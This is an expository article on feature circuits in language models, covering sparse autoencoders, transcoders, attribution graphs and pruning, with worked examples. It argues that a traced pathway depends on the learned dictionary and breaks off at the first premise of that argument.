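# Feature circuits in language models, and how far they depend on the learned dictionary

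## Features, dictionaries and circuits

A feature circuit is a graph that researchers draw to explain why a language model gave a particular output. Its nodes include features, which are units that stay at zero on most text and become active on a recognisable kind of text, such as Polish surnames. Its arrows run from the words of the prompt, through the features, to the predicted next word, and show how strongly each feature raised or lowered later ones. In a much-discussed example, the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the arrows lead from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Drawing such graphs is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network's computation from its weights and internal activity.

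Researchers get the features by training a second network, called a *dictionary*, on recordings of the model's internal activity. Most disputes about feature circuits arise because the features depend on this separately trained dictionary.

### The parts of the model

A language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that might come next. The models at issue here are transformers. A transformer holds one vector, a list of numbers, for each token of the text, and its layers revise that vector step by step. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the *residual stream*. No layer overwrites it; each computes something and adds the result. A layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads, and each head copies information from the streams of earlier tokens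 into the stream of the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each token's stream separately. For a single token, with the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}};\ \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

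An MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number (ReLU, for instance, turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get back to the size of the stream. The numbers between the two matrices are the *neurons*, and there are typically four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions.

Every layer adds to the stream, so the input to a late layer is the sum of what the earlier layers wrote, leaving aside a rescaling step called normalisation. Tracing is feasible because this sum can be split into each layer's contribution. It becomes harder at the nonlinear function inside each MLP, because the function's output is not the sum of what each contribution would produce alone.

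### Why neurons made poor units

The first circuits consisted of neurons. In March 2020 *Zoom In*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, proposed looking for meaningful algorithms in the connections between neurons. The project that followed did this for vision models. In December 2021 Elhage, Nanda and colleagues applied the idea to very small transformers without MLP layers. They could explain a good deal about these models in terms of attention heads, including "induction heads", which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. They reported much less success with MLP layers.

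Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A reader who finds that neuron in a circuit learns very little from it.

The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network can represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction in the vector space and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in networks small enough to inspect completely. One network had to compress five properties of differing importance into two numbers and then recover them through a ReLU. When the properties were present most of the time, the network gave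 the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the properties in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Overlapping directions interfere with each other. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a reading along one direction also picks up about 0.31 (the cosine of 72°) of the value of each neighbour, and about −0.81 of the value of each of the two directions further off. A ReLU removes the negative contributions, and a small negative bias can remove part of the positive ones. The remaining interference does little harm as long as the properties rarely occur together. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost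 perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$.

It is unclear how much of the polysemanticity in real models comes from superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues were very unsure how far their results generalise. Bricken and colleagues give an example of a polysemantic neuron without superposition. In their example, a network has one neuron that is either on or off, and four mutually exclusive, equally common properties each call for a different next token. If the neuron detects only one property, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If the neuron turns on for either of two properties, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. In their survey *Feature Superposition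 in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) add that neurons will also be polysemantic if features lie along perpendicular directions that happen to be rotated away from the neurons. They report that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model.

Dictionary learning assumes the superposition picture, in which a representation is made up of many directions, few of them active at once, each scaled by a single number. Shi and colleagues point out that a dictionary will return a decomposition of this kind even where the model's representation does not have that form.

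### Sparse autoencoders

Suppose the picture is roughly right. Then each activation vector in the model is a sum of a few directions from a long, unknown list, and the task is to find the list. The *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) became the standard tool in 2023, with Bricken and colleagues and with Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. It is a network with one hidden layer. Given an activation vector $h$ from a fixed place in the model, it computes

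$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The first formula is the encoder: row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction that feature $i$ reads, and the feature becomes active if $h$ points far enough along it. The second is the decoder: column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that feature $i$ writes, scaled by its activation. There are many more features than dimensions, often 32 times as many or more. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise

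$$\underbrace{\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2}_{\text{reconstruction error}} + \underbrace{\lambda\,\|z\|_1}_{\text{sparsity penalty}}$$

The two terms pull against each other. With the first alone, a wide enough dictionary could copy its input perfectly and isolate nothing. The second term, the sum of all activations, makes every active feature cost something, so the dictionary has to get by with a few. The researcher picks $\lambda$ and thereby the exchange rate between accuracy and sparsity. What researchers usually report afterwards is L0, the average number of features active on a token. (The penalty uses the sum because a count has no useful gradient to train on. An unwanted side effect is that training also shrinks the activations of features that ought to be on, and later designs replace the penalty or the ReLU to avoid this. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest values, and JumpReLU gives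 each feature a threshold of its own.)

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the MLP of a one-layer model with 512 neurons. The dictionary they studied most closely has 4,096 features, but they trained others with between 512 and 131,072. The training objective doesn't determine which size is right. They were agnostic about whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact, though they noted that similar features turned up across different models. Shi and colleagues call the learned units "latents" because it has yet to be established that they are the model's features, but most papers on circuits call them "features".

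### From features to circuits

A list of features is not enough to tell what the model does with them. Cunningham and colleagues began to study this in 2023 by taking a feature that predicts a closing bracket and searching earlier layers for the features that activate it. In 2024 Marks and colleagues put SAE features into the model's chain of computation and estimated how much each one mattered to a task. According to Shi and colleagues, about 100 features explained most of a 70-million-parameter model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. The circuits the researchers actually interpreted were smaller and explained much less.

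SAE circuits are difficult to trace through MLPs. An SAE feature is usually a dense mixture of very many neurons, so the route from a feature before the MLP to a feature after it passes through all those neurons and their nonlinearities. Researchers can still measure the effect on a given prompt, but Dunefsky and colleagues ask how far the result applies to other prompts. Suppose that on one input a feature for Polish surnames turns on some later feature. Measuring this effect doesn't show whether English surnames would also turn on the later feature, or whether it stays off in some texts where the Polish feature is active. Averaging over many inputs hides the effect on any single input.

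Their remedy was the *transcoder*, an idea that others had proposed before but not explored. It has the same form as an SAE and a different target. It reads the input $x$ of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output:

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The training objective again has two parts, $\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, where $z$ is the vector of feature activations. When a transcoder replaces the MLP, a few active features take the place of many active neurons, and each feature writes in a fixed direction. The strength of the direct connection between two features in different layers is then the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a factor that depends only on the trained weights.

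Transcoder features seemed no less interpretable than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues shuffled 50 features from a transcoder with 50 from an SAE and judged them without knowing which was which. They found 41 of the transcoder's features interpretable and 38 of the SAE's. In their models, of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also matched or beat SAEs on accuracy at a given sparsity. But Shi and colleagues cite a later comparison on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, in which transcoders were less accurate at all six layers tested. Each team may have tuned one method better than the other.

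The next step joined the layers together. A transcoder of the kind just described is a *per-layer transcoder* (PLT), since its features write only to the layer that they read from. When a property persists through the model, each PLT may have to learn it again. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) instead, whose features read at one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. With $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ for the predicted output of that layer's MLP:

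$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

So each feature has one encoder direction but a separate decoder direction for every layer that it writes to. All layers train jointly on the objective

$$\sum_{\ell}\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}\tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

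where $y^{\ell}$ is the true MLP output and $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ strings together all the decoder directions of feature $i$. The tanh curve flattens out at 1, so a strongly active feature costs hardly more than a moderately active one, and the penalty comes close to counting active features. Multiplying by the length of the decoder vectors closes a loophole, namely making activations tiny and decoder vectors huge.

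| Dictionary | Reads | Predicts |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | activations at one place in the model | the same activations |
| PLT | the input of one MLP layer | the output of that MLP layer |
| CLT | the residual stream at each layer | the output of every MLP layer, as a sum over features at that layer and all earlier ones |

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models. They used these CLTs to build *attribution graphs*, which record the influences between active features on a single prompt. They published the method in March 2025, together with a companion paper of case studies on Haiku. When they replaced every MLP of the 18-layer model with the largest CLT, the top prediction stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. The test excluded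 easy prompts by using only those that the model got right with less than 80% confidence. In each graph, the researchers add correction terms that make up for the CLT's errors on that prompt.

Within months, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a public library that computes such graphs for open models of up to 14 billion parameters. Earlier open software had stopped at 2 billion. The Neuronpedia website runs the library, so anyone can trace a prompt there without writing code. Users still need transcoders trained for the model they are studying.

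### Modelling what a model computes

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (August 2025), Chris Olah writes that he had underappreciated how radical the move from SAEs to transcoders was. An SAE models a representation and, in his words, "When one models representation, much can be forgiven." The SAE's features describe a vector that is there regardless. If each feature has a clear meaning and together they account for the vector, the description is valid. It might be awkward for understanding what the model does next, but it will not mislead.

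A transcoder models an MLP's computation, but it might have clearly interpretable features and a low error on its training data and still compute its outputs by a different method from the MLP's. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms, where many different procedures produce the same sorted list. If the methods differ, the transcoder and the MLP may give different outputs on unusual inputs. Olah also argues that each transcoder layer has to match the model's true intermediate values after a single nonlinear step, which limits how much its method can differ. Sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every operation would probably be the same program. He still thinks the methods could differ enough to worry about, though he calls his note preliminary and says his confidence is low throughout.

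The distinction between representation and computation is perhaps less sharp than this suggests. The SAE circuits of Marks and colleagues also made causal claims, but in those circuits the model's own MLP layers carried out the computation between features, and the dictionary supplied only the features. In a transcoder graph the dictionary supplies the connections as well. Shi and colleagues conclude that the fixed strength of a connection between two transcoder features is a property of the replacement network, and holds for the model only to the extent that the replacement approximates it. Ameisen and colleagues had already said that their replacement might use different mechanisms from the original, and they tested their graphs by perturbing features and checking the effects. The results mostly agreed with the graphs, with some deviations.

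Tracing the same prompt with another dictionary could therefore produce a different graph, perhaps one that is just as readable and whose predictions are just as accurate. This raises the question of whether a traced pathway is a property of the model or of the dictionary.

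## How a pathway through features is computed

Researchers trace feature circuits in two main ways. They can insert SAE features into the original model and use gradients to estimate how much each feature affects the output. Or they can build attribution graphs by replacing the model's MLP layers with transcoders and using the transcoders' weights to calculate how much one feature influences another.

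### Circuits of SAE features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million parameters. At each of these places they rewrite the activation vector $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i\,v_i + b + \epsilon$$

where $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $v_i$ is the direction it writes, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon$ is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. In their SAEs, $\epsilon$ held between 1% and 15% of the variance. The two sides are equal, because $\epsilon$ is simply the remainder, so the rewriting leaves the model's output unchanged. But the feature activations are now variables in the model's computation, and one can ask what the model would do if one of them had a different value.

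Answering that takes a pair of prompts and a number to measure. For "The teacher" and "The teachers", the number $m$ could be the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". The *indirect effect* of a feature is the change in $m$ when the model reads "The teacher" (the clean prompt) but the feature takes the value it has on "The teachers" (the patch prompt):

$$\text{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}}) \;\approx\; \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a_{\text{clean}}} (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

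The exact version requires a separate run of the model for every feature. The approximation on the right requires only two forward passes and one backward pass for all features together. It treats the model as linear between the two values, and Marks and colleagues found that this underestimates effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. In their experiments, they therefore took the gradient at ten points between the two values, which is more accurate but takes more computation.

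They then drop every node and edge whose estimated effect is below a threshold. The effect of an edge is how much the earlier node changes the later one, multiplied by how much the later one changes $m$. They subtract any part of that influence that runs through a node in between, since other edges already account for it. Finally, they average over many pairs of prompts. The error term $\epsilon$ at each place stays in the graph as a single node, with edges in and out like any other.

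A threshold of 0.1 gave them an 86-node circuit for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the model has to choose between "do" and "does". The circuit has two routes. In one, features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and then promote matching verbs. In the other, features that detect the boundary of the relative clause help to carry the same information to its end. To measure how much of the model's behaviour a circuit $C$ explains, they replaced every node outside it by its average value and computed

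$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node replaced by its average. This is the circuit's *ablation faithfulness*. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone preserves the model's whole preference for the right verb. The 86 nodes scored 0.21, so most of the preference depended on nodes that nobody had labelled. (The score starts at layer 2, because the earliest features mostly handle particular words, and the test sentences used other words.)

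In this method, the dictionary determines which nodes can exist. If the SAE has no feature for a concept, that concept can enter the graph only inside an error node, mixed with everything else the SAE missed at that place. The edges depend less on the dictionary, since they run through the model's own layers.

### The local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues begin instead with a *replacement model*, in which a CLT's reconstructions replace the outputs of the MLP layers. The largest CLT on the 18-layer research model, with 10 million features, had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. The 30-million-feature CLT on Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active. When the replacement model runs without correction, these errors compound, because each layer's features are computed from a residual stream that earlier reconstructions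 have already distorted, and the training data did not include such streams. As a result, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original model's on only about half of the test prompts.

Before drawing a graph, the researchers therefore build a *local replacement model*, which is valid for a single prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its internal activity. At each layer and token, they take the difference between the MLP's true output and the CLT's reconstruction and add it back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns, so each attention head copies from earlier tokens with the same weights as in the original run. Finally, they freeze the numbers by which the model divides the stream when normalising it. The only nonlinear steps left are the features' thresholds.

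The local replacement model matches every activation and output score of the original on the prompt it was built for. This is not evidence for the features, because the correction constants force the match. Even if a dictionary were so bad that none of its features ever became active, the match would be just as exact, because the constants would contain practically everything the MLP layers wrote. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it everywhere else. Testing whether the two models use the same mechanism requires changing something in both and comparing the responses.

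### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has nodes for the *embeddings* of the prompt's tokens (the vectors that the model starts from), the active features at each token, the errors at each layer and token, and the *logits* (the scores of possible next tokens). By default, the circuit-tracer library of Hanna and colleagues includes the most likely next tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

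The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is the activation of $s$ multiplied by a *virtual weight*:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

If both features are on the same token, in per-layer transcoders, and only the residual stream connects them, then $w_{s \to t}$ is the dot product of the direction that $s$ writes and the direction that $t$ reads. Dunefsky and colleagues had derived this formula in 2024. A CLT feature can write to several layers before $t$, and attention heads can carry what it writes to other tokens, so the general formula adds up all these routes:

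$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\!\top} J_{\ell \to t}\; W_{\text{enc},t}$$

Here $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers of features $s$ and $t$. The matrix $J_{\ell \to t}$ maps a change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and the token of $s$ to the resulting change at the layer and token of $t$, counting only paths along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. One backward pass from $t$ gives all the edges into it.

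Because everything between the features is linear, the edges into a feature add up to its *pre-activation*, the value to which the feature then applies its threshold:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes these edge values as exact, given the attention patterns and normalisation. They are exact for the local replacement model, whereas a gradient estimate in an SAE circuit approximates an effect in the original model.

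The dictionary therefore affects the pathway in two ways. It determines which features can be nodes, as in SAE circuits, and it also supplies the writing direction of $s$ and the reading direction of $t$. Only $J$ comes from the original model. Two dictionaries may each have a feature that a reader would label "Texas", but with different connections. Error nodes in an attribution graph are constants, so they have no incoming edges, and a path traced backwards stops when it reaches one.

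### A graph worked by hand

Suppose a model sees "Dallas" in its input and has to predict "Austin", and its graph has five nodes: the embedding of "Dallas", a Texas feature, a later feature that promotes the word "Austin", an error node from the same layer as the Texas feature, and the logit for "Austin". The numbers are invented.

The embedding contributes 2.0 to the Texas feature, which has no other input. This is above the feature's threshold, so its activation is 2.0. If the virtual weight from the Texas feature to the Austin feature is 0.9, the edge between them is $2.0 \times 0.9 = 1.8$. The error node adds another 1.2, and the Austin feature's activation is 3.0. The remaining edges lead to the logit:

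| From | To | Edge | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | Texas feature | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Texas feature | Austin feature | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Error | Austin feature | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Austin feature | logit | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Texas feature | logit | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Error | logit | −1.0 | 0.2 |

The logit is $3.0 + 1.0 - 1.0 = 3.0$. For the last column, one removes the minus signs and divides each edge by the total going into its target. These shares form a matrix $A$, with a row for each target and a column for each source. (It is a normalised version of the table of edges, although the two share a letter.) Multiplying the shares along a path gives the strength of the path, and summing over paths of every length gives the *indirect influence* of each node on each other node:

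$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The Texas feature reaches the logit directly, with a share of 0.2, and through the Austin feature, with $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, so its influence is 0.56. "Dallas" acts only through the Texas feature and also gets 0.56. The Austin feature gets 0.6. The error node gets $0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.44$. (With several logits, one averages their rows of $B$, weighted by the probability of each token.)

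Pruning the graph means ranking the nodes by influence and keeping the highest-ranked ones until they account for a chosen fraction of the total, usually 80%. The total here is 2.16. The Austin feature, the Texas feature and "Dallas" account for 1.72 of it, or 79.6%, so pruning keeps them and removes the error node. The pruned graph is a chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin. It doesn't show that 40% of the Austin feature's input came from an unexplained source, or that the same source also lowered the logit.

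If we use a dictionary that lacks the Texas feature but is otherwise identical, what that feature used to write becomes part of the error. The error's edge to the Austin feature grows from 1.2 to 3.0, and its edge to the logit goes from −1.0 to 0. The original model has not changed, and the Austin feature's activation and the logit are both still 3.0, but no path leads back to "Dallas" any more.

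### Pruning and grouping

Real graphs need heavy pruning because about a hundred features are active on each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The default settings of Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges about five-hundredfold. The remaining edges carry about 98% of the influence left after the nodes are pruned.

Pruning depends on the dictionary too. If one dictionary has a single broad feature for a concept and another splits that concept among ten narrow features, the broad feature may rank high enough to stay while some or all of the narrow ones are pruned. The ranking also ignores signs, so a node whose positive and negative effects cancel can outrank one with a small but consistent effect.

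Computing the whole graph before pruning it would be wasteful on long prompts, so the researchers can instead start from the logits and trace the inputs of only the most influential features found so far, counting the others as errors. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts circuit tracing to diffusion models, similarly combines features that it has found but not traced further into "truncation-error" nodes. This keeps the sums correct. An error node in graphs like these can mean either that the dictionary missed something or that the computation stopped early.

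A pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group features by hand into *supernodes*. Ameisen and colleagues use the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the three become one supernode. In the resulting diagram, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" promote features for writing D, A and G in the right positions, and these promote "DAG".

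The researchers tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all the cases they needed. They group features because a dictionary's units are often narrower than the concept a reader has in mind. For example, they wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a general "say during" feature that was active on all of them, but found none. A supernode with that label would contain different features on different prompts, and a reader couldn't tell this from the label.

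Researchers also use influence to estimate how much a group of features matters. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct next word is "an" only because "accountant" follows it. The graphs contained features for the planned word, and a larger share of the influence ran through them when a model correctly chose "an" than when it failed to, though this share was never large. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that much of the influence runs through features for articles in general, which promote both "a" and "an".

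### How much of the graph is unexplained

Ameisen and colleagues score a graph on completeness and replacement, as summarized in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026). *Completeness* is the fraction of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and embeddings rather than errors, with each node weighted by its influence on the logit. *Replacement* is the fraction of the influence on the logit that traces back to the embeddings through features alone.

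In the example worked by hand, the replacement score is 0.56, the influence of the only embedding. To compute the completeness score, note that the logit gets 0.8 of its input from features, the Austin feature gets 0.6 of its input from the Texas feature, and the Texas feature gets all of its input from "Dallas". The average of these fractions, weighted by 1, 0.6 and 0.56, is $1.72 / 2.16 \approx 0.80$. Replacement is the stricter score because an error anywhere along a path rules out the whole path, while completeness still counts the other steps.

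For two representative graphs of the same prompt on the 18-layer model, made with 10-million-feature dictionaries, the scores were:

| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| PLTs | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) explain nearly the same share of a typical node's input, but the PLT graph has far fewer unbroken paths from the prompt to the output, probably because PLT paths have more steps. If each step is about 80% explained, a two-step path is 64% explained and a four-step path is 41% explained. In averages over 260 prompts, switching from PLTs to CLTs improved the scores more than any other change. Adding features also helped, with diminishing returns.

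Pruning lowers the scores because pruned nodes count as errors. For another acronym prompt, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with the 55 nodes left at the default setting, and to 0.58 with the 27 left at a harsher setting. The paper's supernode diagrams are smaller still. The researchers deliberately did not score them because the diagrams omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that indicate that a prompt is about arithmetic.

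Scores from different sources may not be comparable. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Neuronpedia's versions count only features in the user's groups, so the same graph can score differently depending on who annotated it.

Better reconstruction does not guarantee a better score either. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* compared three dictionaries on 300 conversations. The one with a nested design reconstructed individual tokens slightly less accurately than an ordinary SAE (normalised error 0.167 against 0.162), but its graphs had the highest completeness and replacement scores at every conversation length. The paper offers hypotheses for why this happened but does not test them.

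Both scores measure how much of the activity a dictionary's features account for, and neither involves changing the original model. A dictionary that reconstructed the MLP outputs perfectly by a different method would have no error nodes and would score 1.0 on both.

Averages also hide prompts on which the method fails completely. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request, written with scrambled letters and scattered capitals, for a macro that searches for passwords. Haiku refused. The graph contained features related to refusal, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The CLT's training data contained little text like this. This failure matters because attempts to get around a model's safeguards often look unusual.

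### Frozen attention

An attention head first compares a *query* vector, computed from the current token's stream, with a *key* vector from each earlier token. It turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1, then copies information from each earlier token in proportion to its weight. Attribution graphs trace what the head copied, but they hold the weights fixed, so they don't explain why the head copied from one token rather than another.

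Sometimes the whole computation is choosing which token to copy. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to the output, so it shows that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" was in the prompt, but not how the model picked out that word. Researchers had used induction heads to explain this kind of copying in much smaller models years before, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that one could see their result as a step backward.

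The same problem arises with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and Haiku answers B. The graph traces this answer to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)" and to the letter itself, but doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. The researchers looked further and found three features that appear to mark a correct answer. Changing these features affected the output, but the graph had not led the researchers to them.

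The completeness and replacement scores do not count the missing influence, because it has no node in the graph. An error node at least shows where an explanation is lacking. In the "DAG" graph, the word "National" has hardly any effect on the output, and the researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend.

### Features that stayed off

Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features. This keeps them manageable, because nearly all of the millions of features in a dictionary are off on any one prompt. But a feature can matter because something switched it off. In Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that stay off when features that respond to familiar names are active. Their suppression is part of why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, but a graph of active features cannot include it.

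To find such features, the researchers compared pairs of prompts about known and unknown people, such as Michael Jordan and the invented "Michael Batkin", and focused on features active on at least one prompt in each pair. They could then add these features to the graph by hand, but this requires guessing what to compare, and the method is appealing partly because it normally avoids such guesses.

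The SAE circuits of Marks and colleagues are less limited in this respect, because they are computed from pairs of prompts. A feature that is inactive on the clean prompt but active on the patch prompt has a nonzero difference $a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}$, so it can have an indirect effect and appear as a node. The edges into it are still a problem, because they depend on the gradient of the feature's activation on the clean prompt, which is zero where a ReLU is off.

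### Adding attention to the graph

Four months after the first attribution graphs, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a way to explain the attention scores. Before a head turns its scores into weights, the score between the current token $q$ and an earlier token $k$ is

$$\text{score}(q, k) = x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

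where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual streams at the two tokens and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix belonging to the head. If an SAE writes each stream as a sum of features, a constant and an error, one can multiply out the product. Each pair of features, one from each token, then contributes

$$a_i\, a_j\; v_i^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, v_j$$

and these terms, along with those that involve constants or errors, add up to the score. The researchers list the largest terms and read off which features made the head attend where it did. With a hundred active features on each token there are 10,000 pairs per head, so they need to know which heads to examine.

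Kamath and colleagues calculate how much each attention head contributes to each edge in the graph. This is hard in transcoder graphs because two features several layers apart can interact through a chain of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the distance. They therefore put an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between neighbouring layers, so that each edge passes through at most one layer of heads.

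They also tried SAEs on the attention outputs and *multitoken transcoders*, which, according to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, replace an attention layer with features that each have their own mixture of the heads' attention patterns. With both alternatives, errors accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs. With residual-stream SAEs, however, the effect of one feature on another through an MLP is no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt at hand, which loses the main advantage that transcoders had over SAE circuits.

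The method explains much of how the model predicts "Sally" after the second "Aunt". At the first "Sally", some attention heads connect features for first names with features for titles that come before names, and copy over the information that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, and copy "Sally". In the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads respond to the "correct answer" features on the option with 1945. How those features became active is still unclear, because error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

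Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, and then whether a banana is red. They found no clear evidence of the features they had expected, which would work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the stated one. In both prompts, the features that register whether the statement is plausible get their input from broadly similar features on the word "banana", and the differences between these did not explain the different answers. However, different heads carried the edges, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. A graph with frozen attention and no record of the heads would show similar sources leading to opposite answers.

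Explaining a head's attention scores does not fully explain its attention. The weight a token receives also depends on the other tokens' scores, so a head may attend to a token mainly because the others scored low. The researchers can inspect those other scores but have no automatic way to find the ones that mattered. Each term in a score also relies on the dictionary's decompositions of both tokens, so a mistake in either one affects the result.

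Others have tried to explain attention from the heads themselves. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for low-dimensional signals that the model writes into one token's stream and a head reads when it sets its attention. They derive these signals from the head's query and key weights. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the space in which a head compares queries and keys into components for particular properties, such as a word's category. Since scores are linear in the query, the paper can calculate how much of a score each component accounts for and how much remains unexplained.

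## Why accurate reconstruction does not fix the mechanism

Suppose a model's residual stream has two dimensions. The first number measures how strongly the text is about an American city, and the second how strongly it is about New York. On one token the stream is (2, 1). Dictionary A has features that write (1, 0) and (0, 1), and it reconstructs the stream exactly with activations of 2 and 1. Dictionary B has features that write (1, 0) and (1, 1), and it also reconstructs the stream exactly, with activations of 1 and 1.

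A later feature reads along (1, −1), so it responds to American cities other than New York. The formula for transcoder edges gives:

| Dictionary | Feature writes | Activation | Edge to the later feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | +2 |
| A | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| B | (1, 0) | 1 | +1 |
| B | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The later feature gets a total input of +1 with either dictionary, but only dictionary A's graph has an inhibitory edge to it, from the New York feature. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error and two active features on this token, so we can't use accuracy or L0 to decide which graph to believe.

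### The argument premise by premise

The general argument runs as follows.

1. Training rewards a dictionary for accurate reconstruction and for sparsity.
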